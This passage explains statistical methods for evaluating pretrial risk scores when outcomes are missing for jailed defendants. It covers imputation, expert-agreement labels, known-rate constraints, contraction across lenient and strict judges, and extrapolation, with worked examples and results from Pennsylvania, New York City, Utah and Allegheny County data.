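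The individual terms are meaningful only when averaged over many defendants. In the example, with both models right, a released long-record defendant contributes 2.8 if they missed court and −1.2 if they came, and neither number is a label for that person. Averages are enough for testing risk scores, which was Coston and colleagues' purpose. To estimate the true positive rate, for instance, they add up the terms for the people a tool flags and divide by the total for everyone.

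Coston and colleagues tested doubly robust estimates on 100,000 simulated cases in which they knew every outcome. An intervention cut the risk by 90 percent, and officials gave it to 71 percent of one group and 40 percent of the other. When the researchers scored two models against recorded outcomes, the worse model got the better score. Scoring on untreated cases alone, the equivalent of testing a bail tool on released defendants, also gave inaccurate results. The doubly robust estimates came closest to the truth, but the test was favourable because the simulated decisions depended only on recorded facts and both models had the right form.

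Three tests of the two models on the Allegheny County hotline data gave different results. The model trained on recorded outcomes did better when tested on recorded outcomes, and there was no difference between the models on calls that nobody investigated. The model of risk without an investigation did better on the doubly robust test. That last result is probably right, because the same model also better predicted which investigated children social workers would later place outside the home, an outcome neither model was trained on. Its AUC for that outcome was 0.62, against 0.48 for the other model, which is slightly worse than guessing.

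Besides exchangeability and positivity, Coston and colleagues assume that the decision in one case doesn't affect the outcome in another. That seems reasonable for hotline calls. The assumption would fail in a bail court if a judge jailed a woman who was going to drive her brother to his hearings.

One proposal for satisfying positivity is to remove cases in which the decision is nearly certain, since the official already knows what to do. For bail, this would remove the defendants whom judges jail almost automatically, and nobody would check whether the judges are right about them.

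### Five methods on the Pennsylvania cases

Steging and Zbiegień tested every method in the first table on the same data, using the bail-status groups described earlier to decide which outcomes were real. They kept a fifth of the cases for testing and trained on the other 72,587.

Only 3.8 percent of defendants missed court, so a model could be right 96 percent of the time by predicting that everyone appears. To prevent this, Steging and Zbiegień trained on balanced sets. Each set contained all the missed dates and an equal number of appearances, and no appearance was used in more than one set. There were about 25 appearances for every missed date, so this produced 25 sets.

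They trained logistic regression, random forest and XGBoost models on these sets. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, and XGBoost builds trees one after another so that each reduces the errors of those before it. Three model types, five methods and 25 sets would make 375 models. They report 348, perhaps because dropping or relabelling the detained defendants left fewer appearances to fill the sets.

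The models' inputs included race and sex but not the magistrate's identity, the date or anything about the bail itself, which a judge would not know before deciding. Steging and Zbiegień reasoned that removing race and sex would only shift their influence to correlated variables.

The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, averaged over the training sets. They measure agreement between predicted and recorded outcomes on a scale from −100 to 100.

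| Test cases and model type | Keep label | Detention as missed date | Drop | Drop and weight | Copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real outcomes** | | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 10.78 | 10.42 | 10.85 | 10.89 | 10.70 |
| Random forest | 11.37 | 9.79 | 11.13 | 11.06 | 10.53 |
| XGBoost | 10.61 | 10.56 | 11.41 | 11.45 | 10.99 |
| **Outcomes affected by detention** | | | | | |
| Logistic regression | 1.25 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
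| Random forest | 2.51 | 1.53 | 1.73 | 1.87 | 1.74 |
| XGBoost | 2.78 | 1.52 | 1.23 | 1.15 | 1.59 |

All the models predict weakly, and their scores on the real outcomes are close together, but their predictions differ much more. Steging and Zbiegień compared the full distribution of predicted risks under each method and found that changing how detained defendants were handled moved the predictions more than changing the type of model did. Keeping the labels, counting detention as a missed date and copying outcomes each gave a clearly distinct distribution.

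The example suggests why weighting, by contrast, gave almost the same predictions as dropping the detained cases. Weighting raises the overall rate from 11.9 to 16 percent but leaves the estimates for short and long records unchanged, so a model that already separates these groups has little to gain. Coston and colleagues also found no improvement from weighting on the hotline data, which they attribute to having plenty of cases and a flexible model.

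The method also changed which facts the XGBoost models relied on. The main charge and the type of lawyer were among the top three under every method. Nine facts were in the top 15 for all five methods, but another twelve were there for three or fewer. A defendant asking why they received a high score could therefore get a different explanation depending on how the researcher labelled other people's cases.

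The test scores cannot show which method is best. Real outcomes exist only for people who were free, so a method could predict those well and still be wrong about people in jail. On the detained cases, if a model correctly predicts that a jailed man would have missed court, the prediction is marked wrong because he is recorded as not having missed it. Keeping the recorded labels scores highest on these cases for all three model types, as expected, because those models were trained on the same kind of labels.

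In the paper's published scores, counting detention as a missed date did worst on the real outcomes for every model type, and keeping the labels gave the best random forest. These scores contradict the claim in the paper's discussion that keeping the labels did worst.

A court couldn't use these models' predictions directly as probabilities. When a model is trained on a balanced set made from data in which 3.8 percent of defendants miss court, a prediction of 50 percent corresponds to a real risk of about 3.8 percent.

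### What each method means in law

Steging and Zbiegień argue that choosing a label is also a legal choice, but decline to say which is right. Keeping the recorded label counts defendants brought to court by deputies as having complied voluntarily. The detention then produces the evidence that seems to justify it, and the label hides the uncertainty about how the person would have behaved if released.

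Counting detention as a missed court date treats a judge's decision to detain a defendant as settling whether the defendant would have appeared if released. If courts then use the resulting score to decide whom to jail, those detentions become missed dates in the next round of training data and reinforce the original judgments. Dropping the cases isn't neutral either. It leaves judges' past decisions unexamined, even though which cases are missing depends on whom those judges distrusted.

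Weighting and copying leave the decision to statisticians. Steging and Zbiegień's main concern with this is that a defendant cannot contest an outcome that never happened. A defendant with a real failure to appear on file can show that they were in hospital or that the court sent the notice to an old address, but a detained defendant cannot prove that they would have come to court if released. Courts might also not disclose how the developers prepared the data or measured similarity, and judges and developers can each treat the result as the other's responsibility.

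An invented label for a past defendant in the training data usually harms someone else, whose risk score it affects years later. This makes the label even harder to challenge, because the current defendant would have to dispute thousands of guesses about strangers. The label shouldn't count as a past failure to appear in the past defendant's own next case, unless an official copies it into their court record.

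### Learning from judges where they agree

If judges never release a certain kind of defendant, there are no released defendants of that kind whose outcomes a researcher can weight or copy. De-Arteaga and colleagues proposed in 2018 that the judges' agreement could supply the label. The researcher trains a model to predict the judges' decisions. If the chance of observing a case's real outcome is below a small threshold (they used 5 percent), the researcher adds the case to the data with the outcome that the judges' decision implies. All other cases keep their observed outcomes, which the researcher can then weight.

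In the test with the hidden harmless hotline calls, a model whose training data included the workers' implied labels gave those calls low risk scores. The method made little difference in the unaltered data.

Their 2021 paper deals with another difficulty. Usually only one expert decides each case, so a confident prediction of the decision may reflect the habits of a single person who handles all such cases. De-Arteaga and colleagues estimate how much each prediction would change if one expert's past decisions counted slightly more, and they keep only the cases in which no expert or small group dominates. The merged label is then

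label = the experts' decision, where they agree; the observed outcome, everywhere else.

Twenty simulated experts decided which emergency patients to prioritize. The recorded outcome was hospital admission, but some patients who were older or in severe pain also needed priority, and the experts usually recognized them. The scores are AUCs for identifying the patients who truly needed priority.

| How the simulated experts behave | Recorded outcomes only | Merged labels |
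|---|---|---|
| Very accurate on most patients, random on the rest | 0.796 | 0.858 |
| Half the experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| All experts turn away 80% of the women who need priority | 0.795 | 0.807 |
| One expert sees 95% of the women and turns them all away | 0.795 | 0.801 |
| All experts turn away all women | 0.795 | 0.602 |

The method worked despite prejudice if some experts did not share it or if it did not fully determine their decisions. It failed when every expert made the same mistake every time, because it cannot distinguish shared prejudice from shared knowledge. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest comparing how often the model selects each group before and after merging the labels. The gap between men and women widened by 0.59 in the failed case and by at most 0.21 in the others, so a large change is a warning sign, but not proof on its own.

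The method works less well for bail than for hotline calls. In the gang-tattoo example, if the court records tattoos, judges' agreement is perfect and all 40 tattooed defendants get the label "missed court", though only 16 of them would have missed it. The judges agreed that a 40 percent risk was too high for release, not that each person would fail to appear. Judges also jail people for reasons unrelated to court dates. Someone held in New Hampshire over a protective order, for example, might attend every hearing.

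Near-unanimous detention may also be rare, as the New York City release rates suggest, which would leave the method few cases to work on. The method does not help when judges act on unrecorded facts. Those facts make decisions look inconsistent in the data, so such cases keep whatever label they had. De-Arteaga and colleagues say the method neither reduces nor worsens this problem.

Researchers can also ask experts to estimate the missing outcomes. Shen and colleagues used records of 2,497 patients who had survived a cardiac arrest, 1,429 of whom had unknown outcomes because treatment was limited or another fatal event occurred. Three to five doctors reviewed each of these cases and estimated the chance that the patient would have recovered with continued treatment. Models that ranked the patients with known outcomes about equally well gave quite different probabilities for the others. Training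 a model to match the doctors' estimates more closely generally made it less accurate on the known outcomes.

A court could ask experienced pretrial officers to read old files and estimate which detained defendants would have returned to court. Their estimates would be opinions, like those of the doctors, which Shen and colleagues don't treat as true outcomes. But an officer could estimate that a jailed defendant had a 40 percent chance of missing court, which is more informative than knowing only that a judge denied release.

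### Using a known overall rate

Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2023), in *Domain constraints improve risk prediction when outcome data is missing*, allow for unrecorded information and use outside facts to limit its possible effects. Their main example is medical testing, but the model can be written for bail. Let z stand for everything relevant that the judge saw and the file lacks. Each defendant has a risk level

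r = b·x + z,

where b holds the effect of each recorded fact. The chance of missing court rises with r. The chance of release depends on a·r + d·x, where a (negative for bail) describes how strongly judges respond to risk, and d describes how recorded facts sway them for reasons other than risk. The model estimates a, b, d and the spread of z together. A simple version of it is equivalent to the Heckman model, which economists have used since the 1970s to correct for samples that are not random.

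Without more information, many combinations fit the data almost equally well. Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints. One is a known overall rate, such as the share of a population that has a disease. The other, which they call the expertise constraint, is that certain facts affect the decision only through risk. For example, a patient's height might affect a doctor's decision to order a cancer test only if it changes the chance of cancer. They prove that, for the simple version, fixing one quantity never makes the estimates of the others less precise on average. In 200 simulated datasets, both constraints also generally brought the estimates closer to the truth.

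They then applied the model to 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. About 51 percent had a mammogram within ten years, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3 percent of those tested. National statistics put the rate for all such women at about 2 percent. The rate among untested women must be about 1 percent, since 0.51 × 3 + 0.49 × 1 is close to 2.

Without the known rate, the model estimated that the risk of breast cancer rises with age and then falls, which contradicts medical evidence. British women usually start routine screening at 50, so younger women who have a mammogram tend to have a specific reason for concern. The known rate kept the model from assigning the same risk to young women who weren't tested. With it, the estimated risks also predicted cancer among untested women who came back for a later visit. In the fifth with the highest predicted risk, 4.1 percent had developed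 cancer, compared with 1.6 percent in the lowest fifth.

Knowing the overall rate would help just as much with bail. If the court in the first example knew that 19 percent of all 1,000 defendants would miss court if released, that would be 190 people. The file records 92 of them, so the other 98 must be among the 230 in jail, a rate of 43 percent. The split of those 98 between defendants with short and long records would still depend on the form of the model.

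No registry records how many defendants would miss court if judges released everyone. Health agencies can survey a whole population for a disease, but a court would have to estimate its rate of missed appearances from the same incomplete data. The other constraint is also hard to defend. Judges weigh danger and guess what people can pay, so nearly any fact about a defendant could affect release for reasons other than the risk of missing court.

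### When researchers have the judge's whole file

Methods that rely on exchangeability would work if researchers knew everything the judge knew. That is impossible when the defendant appears in court, but in Utah a judge makes the first release decision alone, from an electronic file. Because there is no hearing, the judge cannot see, for example, whether a relative has come to support the defendant. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, obtained these files for 9,855 first arrests in four Utah counties. Each file contained the charges, the arresting officer's sworn account and any criminal history the judge looked up. In a randomly chosen half of the cases, it also included the PSA scores.

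The officer's account is ordinary prose, so Imai and colleagues used an open language model to turn it into numbers that an outcome model could use. They then applied the doubly robust method.

The assumption is more plausible here than almost anywhere else in bail research, but it isn't certain. The analysis used the defendant's age, sex and race, the PSA's inputs and scores, and the text of the officer's account. A judge who looked up an old case could have read details that the PSA's inputs reduce to a count, or could have remembered the defendant. Judges also released few people without cash bail, only about 18 percent of those whose PSA scores they did not see, so the outcome of each person released this way has to stand in for about five others.

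Imai and colleagues use these estimates for what they call a triage score. An ordinary risk score estimates only what a defendant would do if released, while a triage score also estimates what the same person would do under cash bail. It divides defendants into those who would come to court either way, those who would miss it either way, those who would come only with bail, and those who would come only without it. Two people with the same risk if released can get different recommendations, because bail might change the behaviour of only one.

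Nobody can see both outcomes for one person, so no data can show how many defendants belong to each type. Imai and colleagues avoid needing these numbers by giving each outcome a separate weight for how bad it is and adding the weights together. Their method is not a score for courts to use, and its recommendations can depend heavily on the weights chosen. In some settings, raising the weight on a missed date after cash bail greatly reduced how often the best policy recommended cash bail.

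The triage score also changes which recorded outcomes are misleading. A jailed defendant's appearance in court is misleading data for a score that estimates behaviour after release, but it is correct data for estimating what happens when a judge sets cash bail, because jail is one effect of cash bail. The outcomes that remain misleading are among the defendants the judges released. "Release" in this study means that the judge required no cash bail, and some of those defendants stayed in jail anyway because of another case, an immigration hold or a psychiatric evaluation. Their records may show no missed dates because they were in jail.

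## Testing a tool by comparing lenient and strict judges

If a court only wants to know whether a tool would choose better than its judges, it can compare judges who release different shares of similar defendants. This avoids most of the guessing about how jailed defendants would have behaved, because a lenient judge's records show what happened when people whom a stricter judge would have jailed were released.

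*The Selective Labels Problem* turned this idea into a test called contraction. The test takes the people a lenient judge released and hypothetically detains more of them, starting with those the tool rates riskiest, until the release rate matches a stricter judge's. The missed court dates among those still released show how the tool would have done at the stricter judge's release rate. The paper applied the test to decisions in health care, insurance and criminal justice. The same five researchers used the idea on New York City's bail judges in the study that Kleinberg led.

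### Contraction with 200 defendants

Suppose a court assigns cases to two judges at random and each hears 100 defendants. The lenient judge releases 90 and the strict judge releases 70. A tool sorts everyone into three bands of predicted risk.

| Predicted risk | Lenient judge: released | Missed court | Strict judge: released | Missed court | Contraction: released | Missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
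| High | 20 | 9 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Medium | 30 | 6 | 24 | 5 | 30 | 6 |
| Low | 40 | 3 | 34 | 2 | 40 | 3 |
| Total | 90 | 18 | 70 | 12 | 70 | 9 |

The lenient judge released 90 people, and 18 of them missed court. To match the strict judge's 70 releases, the researcher detains the 20 people in the tool's high band. Nine of those 20 had missed court, which leaves 9 absences among the other 70. Of the 70 people the strict judge released, 12 missed court. Using the tool would have prevented three more absences than the strict judge did, with the same number of people in jail.

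A court using the tool could match the strict judge's 12 absences by jailing 13 or 14 people from the high band, whereas the strict judge jailed 20 more people than the lenient one did.

Detaining more people reduces absences no matter how a court chooses them. Choosing 20 of the 90 at random would have left about 14 absences. The strict judge's choices left fewer than that, and the tool's choices left fewer still.

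If the lenient judge heard N cases and released n people, and the target release rate is r, the researcher detains n − rN more people. Here that is 90 − 0.7 × 100, or 20. The failure rate is the number of released people who miss court divided by N, the total the judge heard. This diluted rate is the right one for counting the absences a policy produces.

The test needs no imputation. The 70 people left at home were all actually released, so their files show whether they came to court. The researcher counts no absences for the 20 newly detained people, because jail staff would bring them to their hearings. The 10 people whom the lenient judge jailed stay in jail, so nobody has to estimate what they would have done if released. The test also doesn't require a record of everything the judges noticed in the courtroom, because the 12 absences among the people the strict judge released already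 reflect what that judge noticed.

The method can only simulate decisions stricter than a judge's own. A researcher can treat some of the people the judge released as if they had been detained, but cannot treat a jailed person as released without guessing how that person would have behaved.

### The New York City study

The New York file has 1,460,462 cases from arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. Kleinberg and colleagues removed people police had sent home with a ticket to appear in court, cases that ended at arraignment, and cases the court had adjourned with a view to dismissing them. That left 758,027 defendants with a release decision. The researchers set aside 203,338 for a final check and worked with the other 554,689.

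Judges released 73.6 percent of defendants, and 15.2 percent of those released missed court. The paper usually calls these absences "crime" because it also analyses national data in which the outcome includes new arrests. In the main New York results, "crime" means failure to appear, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under state law. The finding that the algorithm could cut "crime" by a quarter therefore means that it could cut the number of people missing court by a quarter.

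The researchers trained an algorithm similar to XGBoost on released defendants in four-fifths of the working data and tested it on the remaining 110,938 cases. Its AUC was 0.707, close to the PSA's in New Mexico.

The algorithm estimated a 62.6 percent chance of missing court for the 1 percent of defendants it ranked riskiest. Judges released almost half of them, and 56.3 percent of those released missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have recognized it and thought that preventing a missed court date didn't justify jail. Court files record judges' decisions but not their risk estimates, so we can't use them to tell which explanation applies to any one judge.

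Comparing judges helps separate the two explanations. If all judges rank defendants correctly by risk and differ only in how much risk they accept, a stricter judge should jail the riskiest of the people a lenient judge would release.

Which judge hears a New York case depends mostly on who is working that day. The researchers grouped cases by borough, courthouse, year, month and day of the week, and kept the 577 groups with at least five judges. Within each group, they sorted judges into fifths by release rate. From the most lenient fifth to the strictest, judges released 82.9, 76.3, 73.3, 69.4 and 60.6 percent of defendants.

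### Whom stricter judges jail

The second most lenient fifth of judges jailed 6.6 more defendants per 100 than the most lenient fifth did. If they had followed the algorithm's ranking, all the extra detentions would have come from the riskiest 12 percent of defendants. The most lenient judges had already jailed the other 5.4 points of that 12 percent. Only 33.2 percent of the extra detentions came from this group. The other two-thirds were defendants with lower predicted risk, while many of the riskiest were released.

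The other stricter groups showed much the same pattern. No stricter group released more people than a more lenient one in any band of predicted risk, so the judges seem to have had similar habits.

The researchers then ran the contraction test. They started with the people whom the most lenient judges had released, simulated detaining more of them, highest predicted risk first, and compared the remaining absences with those among people released by each stricter group of judges.

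| | Second most lenient fifth | Average of the four stricter fifths |
|---|---|---|
| Extra defendants jailed, compared with the most lenient fifth | 6.6 points | 13.0 points |
| Fall in absences if chosen at random | 8.0% | 15.7% |
| Fall in absences under the judges' choices | 9.9% | 18.7% |
| Fall in absences if the algorithm chooses | 20.1% | 32.9% |
| Extra jailing the algorithm needs to match the judges | 2.8 points | 6.3 points |

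The random row gives the extra share jailed divided by the 82.9 percent whom the most lenient judges released. The stricter judges jailed 13 more people in every 100 and reduced absences by 18.7 percent. Choosing those extra people at random would have reduced absences by 15.7 percent, so the judges' selection added little. The algorithm needed about half as much extra jailing to achieve the same reduction as the stricter judges.

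The algorithm's advantage was somewhat smaller against the strictest judges, who jailed 22.3 more people in every 100 than the most lenient judges did. It could still have matched the strictest judges' reduction in absences with only half as many extra detentions, or reduced absences by 62 percent more with the same number.

Contraction also gives an estimate of the effects of a simple policy in which software warns a judge who is about to release someone above a certain predicted risk. Kleinberg and colleagues tried four thresholds, basing them somewhat arbitrarily on the risk of the people stricter judges jail.

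| The software warns above this risk | Extra defendants jailed | Fall in absences |
|---|---|---|
| 39.7% | 2.9 points | 11.8% |
| 35.1% | 4.4 points | 16.9% |
| 33.8% | 5.0 points | 18.7% |
| 30.7% | 6.7 points | 23.4% |

About 11.3 percent of all defendants missed court under the judges' own decisions, so a fall of 11.8 percent means about 1.3 fewer absences per 100 defendants. This requires jailing 2.9 more people per 100, more than half of whom would have come to court anyway. At the lowest threshold, about six in ten of the additional people jailed would have come. The estimates assume that judges follow every warning.

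### Ranking every defendant

Contraction can't test a tool that jails fewer people, though a court might prefer one. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore also simulated a policy they call re-ranking, in which the algorithm orders all defendants by predicted risk and the court releases those with the lowest risk, up to a chosen number. Judges had jailed some of these defendants, so the researchers imputed their outcomes from released defendants with similar recorded facts. They trained the algorithm on one part of the working data, used a second to impute outcomes and tested the result on a third. This kept chance patterns in the training cases from making the algorithm look better than it was.

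Kleinberg and colleagues estimated in their 2018 paper that re-ranking defendants would reduce absences by 24.7 percent at the judges' own release rate, or reduce the number of people jailed by 41.9 percent at the judges' own absence rate. The abstract of the 2017 working paper gave 24.8 and 42.0 percent.

Most tools that courts use are closer to logistic regression than to this algorithm. In the working paper, a logistic regression also outperformed the judges, but the algorithm's gain was 25 percent larger.

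The algorithm also did better than each of the 25 judges with the most cases, so a single poor judge didn't produce the result. The estimated gains were smaller in national data on 151,461 felony defendants from 40 large urban counties. Re-ranking defendants would cut failures, meaning missed court dates or new arrests, by 18.8 percent at the same release rate, or cut detentions by 24.5 percent at the same failure rate.

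New York judges may have worried about new crimes even though the law allowed them to consider only the risk of missing court. If so, jailing someone with a low risk of missing court wasn't necessarily a mistake. But releasing the same share of people, chosen for their low predicted risk of missing court, would also have cut re-arrests by 11.1 percent, and re-arrests for murder, rape and robbery by 13.3 percent.

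Imputation is the weak point of all these estimates, because judges may have jailed people for good reasons that aren't in the file. Kleinberg and colleagues ran two checks.

One way to test the policy was to divide it into swaps. Each swap jails a risky person whom judges released and releases a safer person whom judges jailed. Estimating the effect of jailing the risky person requires no imputation, because the file records whether they missed court. Most of the gain came from this half of the swaps. In the last swaps, the algorithm even released people of above-average risk, because it could still jail much riskier people whom judges had released.

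The other was a worst-case calculation. Suppose the algorithm gives 100 defendants a 30 percent risk, judges as a whole release 60 of them, and the most lenient judges release 75. The calculation uses the 30 percent estimate for the 15 people whom only the lenient judges would release, because outcomes in the lenient judges' cases matched the predictions. For the 25 people whom even lenient judges jail, it multiplies the risk by a factor α and caps the result at 100 percent.

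| Value of α | Risk for the 25 whom even lenient judges jail | Absences expected if all 40 jailed people went home |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 12 |
| 2 | 60% | 19.5 |
| Unlimited | 100% | 29.5 |

Putting no limit on α means assuming that everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. Even under that assumption, the algorithm kept 58.3 percent of its estimated reduction in absences and 44.2 percent of its estimated reduction in jailing. The table applies those shares to the published figures.

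| Policy, per 1,000 defendants | Jailed | Missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Judges' actual decisions | 264 | 113 |
| Re-ranking, same number jailed | 264 | 85 |
| Re-ranking, same number of absences | 154 | 113 |
| Worst case, same number jailed | 264 | 97 |
| Worst case, same number of absences | 215 | 113 |

The worst case is surely too pessimistic, since it assumes lenient judges had perfect foresight about everyone they jailed. If judges followed the rankings, the true gain would probably lie between the two versions. But the calculation, like contraction, still depends on random assignment and accurate release records.

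### Whether judges hear similar defendants

If a lenient judge works in a courthouse where most charges are minor, few of the defendants that judge releases will miss court, regardless of the tool. Contraction would then overstate the tool's performance because the caseload was easier.

New York doesn't assign judges or defendants to hearings at random, but Kleinberg and colleagues found that within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, defendants' recorded characteristics had no systematic relationship to how lenient their judge was. The judges' caseloads were probably similar in unrecorded ways too, because a schedule that doesn't sort defendants by their recorded characteristics is unlikely to sort them by their manner or clothes.

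The assumption may not hold elsewhere. Some courts send domestic violence or drug cases to particular judges, and a rural county may have only one magistrate, which leaves nobody to compare. The file must also identify the judge in each case, at least by code number.

### Whether lenient judges notice more

Contraction starts from a lenient judge's decisions, so the tool's results also reflect whatever that judge knew. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that, at each level of predicted risk, the people lenient judges release are no safer on average than those stricter judges release. They don't have to assume that all judges rank defendants in the same order.

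The gang-tattoo example shows how this comparison can mislead. Of 100 young defendants, 12 of the 60 without a tattoo would miss court, as would 16 of the 40 with one. A lenient judge notices tattoos and releases only the 60 without one. A strict judge ignores tattoos and releases 50 of the 100 at random, so about 14 miss court. Suppose a useless tool then detains 10 of the lenient judge's 60 at random. About 10 of the remaining 50 miss court. The tool appears to beat the strict judge, with 10 absences to 14, but only because the lenient judge had already detained the defendants with tattoos.

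The researchers tested for this by training a model only on people released by the most lenient judges, then using it to predict outcomes for people released by stricter judges. In the tattoo example, the model would predict that 20 percent of the people released by the strict judge would miss court, but the actual rate is 28 percent. In the New York data, the predictions closely matched the actual rates for all four stricter groups, across the whole range of risk. Differences as large as the one in the example therefore seem unlikely.

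A judge who is worse at predicting who will miss court, but jails more people, could still pass this test. Suppose 28 of 100 similar-looking defendants would miss court. A lenient judge jails 20, all of whom would have missed it, so 8 of the 80 released do. A strict judge jails 40, of whom 22 would have missed it, so 6 of the 60 released do. Both released groups miss court at a rate of 10 percent, so the predictions would fit, although the lenient judge was far more accurate. A tool that detained 20 more of the lenient judge's released defendants at random would, on average, tie with the strict judge at 6 absences.

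The working paper's second test compares each judge with themselves, since the same judge often releases more people in some months or courthouses than in others. According to Kleinberg and colleagues, if judges used unrecorded information well, the defendants they release should miss court less often than predicted in periods when they release more people than usual. The data showed almost no such effect. When a judge's release rate was 10 percentage points higher than usual, the absence rate was 0.12 points higher, with a margin of error about twice that.

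It isn't clear that this test should come out in the expected direction. A judge may release more people one month because the defendants seemed more trustworthy in ways the file doesn't show, which would make absences lower than predicted. But a judge who simply becomes more lenient will also release people they have doubts about, which would make absences higher than predicted. The two effects could cancel out, so a result near zero is weaker evidence than it looks.

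The paper also tests whether unrecorded information helps judges. The researchers trained a model to predict from the recorded facts whether a judge would release a defendant, then ranked defendants by that prediction. Releasing people in this order did much better than the judges' actual decisions. The judges had everything in the file plus what they saw in court, so whatever led them to depart from their usual pattern seems to have made their decisions worse on average. However, this rule would release some people whom judges had jailed, and researchers can only estimate those people's outcomes.

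Stricter judges may instead be less skilled. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design*, a 2026 article on this kind of comparison between decision-makers, discusses a study of radiologists reading chest X-rays. Those who more often diagnosed pneumonia in healthy patients also more often missed it in sick ones. If strict judges similarly jailed more of the reliable defendants and released more of the risky ones, a tool could easily beat them without being better than a good judge.

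According to the article, this pattern can arise even among equally able people who differ in how much they mind making errors, because some take more trouble over each case. The article suggests this may be less of a worry in criminal courts, where judges begin from a strong presumption of innocence. In New York, the stricter groups had fewer absences than the most lenient one, but only a little fewer than random detention would have produced.

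### Whether jail prevents every missed date

Contraction assumes that the people it detains miss no court dates. Kleinberg and colleagues treat this effect of jail as known, and the assumption is nearly right for someone who stays in jail until the case ends. It is less reliable when court records are wrong about who was in jail, or when detention lasts only part of the case.

Some court data, such as Philadelphia's, include a recorded absence for a few defendants listed as detained. In the example, if one of the strict judge's 30 jailed defendants had such an entry, the judge's total would rise from 12 to 13. The tool's total would stay at 9 because the test counts no absences for anyone the tool would detain. This makes the tool look slightly better than it is. A researcher can avoid the problem by also counting no absences for people the judges jailed, if the file correctly identifies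 them.

Errors in the other direction can matter more. Suppose 10 of the lenient judge's 30 medium-risk defendants never left jail but the file lists them as released, perhaps because a clerk entered the bail order and nobody checked whether the family paid. Jail staff brought them to court, so the medium band has only 4 recorded absences instead of 6. Contraction would then leave 7 absences instead of 9, making the tool look better than it is. The same mistake in the strict judge's file would make the strict judge look better.

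These mistakes also distort the release rates that the test depends on. In this example, the lenient judge actually released 80 people, so the researcher is matching release rates that don't describe who was free. The Pennsylvania "bond terminated" cases would cause this problem, and the researcher would have to resolve them, ideally with jail records, before ranking judges by leniency.

Late release, by contrast, can bias a comparison at equal release rates against the tool. If strict judges set higher bail, more of their released defendants will have spent the first weeks in jail, when they couldn't miss court. The strict judges' defendants will have few absences partly because the judges used more detention than their release rates show.

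Contraction also treats the newly detained people as staying in jail until the end of the case. If a court followed the tool's advice by setting bail, some would pay and go home after a week or two, and could then miss court. Absences would therefore fall by less than estimated, and jailing would rise by less than estimated.

### What the test cannot reach

Contraction can't test release rates higher than the most lenient judge's. The most lenient fifth of New York judges released 82.9 percent of defendants, so the test can't show what would happen if the city released 95 percent. Harris County released people on a bond in 85 percent of its 2019 misdemeanour cases, which is already beyond that range. A reform that aims to empty the jails needs evidence about the people whom lenient judges still detain, and contraction can't provide it because it only uses the people those judges released.

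De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that defendants whom the law bars from release are missing from the training data. They are also missing from the test, so a tool could be badly wrong about them and still pass.

For the same reason, contraction tests the tool only in combination with a lenient judge's decisions. In the example with 200 defendants, a court that used the tool alone to release 70 people might release some of the 10 whom the lenient judge jailed, which contraction never does. The two policies release the same people only if the tool would also have jailed all 10. The more the tool and the judge disagree about those 10, the less we can learn from the test about the tool alone.

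The test also uses few cases, because every estimate of the tool's performance comes from the lenient judge's files and the other judges' files serve only for comparison. With 100 cases per judge, the difference between 9 absences and 12 could easily be chance. Each judge would need more than 800 cases before the difference between 9% and 12% was twice its standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance).

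Pooling the most lenient fifth of judges, as the New York study did, gives many more cases but lowers the highest release rate available for the comparison, because the group's average release rate is below that of its most lenient judge.

Identifying the lenient judges is also uncertain. The New York groups averaged about 13 judges and 909 cases, or roughly 70 cases per judge. A judge who would release 74 percent of defendants in the long run could easily release 69 or 79 percent of a particular 70. Some judges are therefore classed as lenient because they happened to get safer defendants that month. This would make the group's released defendants look a little too good and favour the tool. Defendants' recorded characteristics were unrelated to leniency, which suggests that the effect in New York was small, but it would probably be larger in a county with a few hundred cases.

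A statistical model of both judges' decisions and defendants' behaviour, like the one Balachandar and colleagues used for cancer screening, can avoid several of these limits. A version for bail can give each judge a separate level of leniency, so it uses all the judges' cases and can evaluate release rates higher than the most lenient judge's.

A model can evaluate more lenient policies than contraction can, but only by making assumptions about its own form, such as that the unrecorded facts that make judges cautious also make people miss court. If judges often react to things unrelated to court attendance, as the New York results suggest, a model that treats every surprising detention as a sign of hidden risk would overestimate how many jailed people would have missed court. Contraction has the advantage of using outcomes that courts observed when there are plenty of cases and judges differ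 widely in leniency. Researchers have little choice but to rely on a model when there are few cases or the policy is more lenient than any current judge.

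## Estimating how all defendants would behave if released

Contraction gives no information about the people whom even lenient judges jail. Extrapolation uses the same differences between judges to estimate the share of all defendants who would miss court if released. A researcher plots each judge's release rate against the share of that judge's released defendants who missed court, fits a line or curve through the points, and extends it to a release rate of 100 percent to get the estimate.

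### A line through three judges

Suppose a court assigns 1,000 defendants at random to each of three judges.

| Judge | Released | Missed court | Rate among the released |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 80 | 16% |
| B | 700 | 140 | 20% |
| C | 900 | 216 | 24% |

The failure-to-appear rate rises by 4 points for every 20-point increase in the share of defendants a judge releases, presumably because strict judges jail mostly riskier people. Extending that trend from judge C's 90 percent release rate to 100 percent raises the failure-to-appear rate from 24 to 26 percent. If judge C had released all 1,000 defendants, about 260 would have missed court. The file shows 216 among those released, so the other 44 would come from the 100 people judge C jailed, a rate of 44 percent.

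As a formula, let π be a judge's release rate and m the failure-to-appear rate among the people that judge released. The researcher fits

m = a + b × π,

and the estimate for everyone is a + b, the value of the line where π = 1. Here a is 0.06 and b is 0.20.

The method works without recorded facts about the defendants because random assignment gives each judge a similar mix of them. Judges can act on anything they notice, such as a sister's promise to drive her brother to court. But the result is an average for the whole group, so it does not show whether any one jailed person would have appeared in court if released.

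The last ten percentage points of the line concern people whom none of the three judges would release. If all 100 people jailed by judge C would have missed court, the true rate is 31.6 percent, and if none would have, it is 21.6 percent. The three judges' results fit either possibility, so the 26 percent estimate depends on assuming that the trend continues. If judge B were the most lenient in the court, the outcomes of 300 people in 1,000 would be missing, and the true rate could be anywhere from 14 to 44 percent.

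Extrapolating further also magnifies chance errors. With only judges A and B, a one-point error in judge B's rate moves the estimate by 2.5 points, compared with 1.5 points for a one-point error in judge C's rate with only judges B and C.

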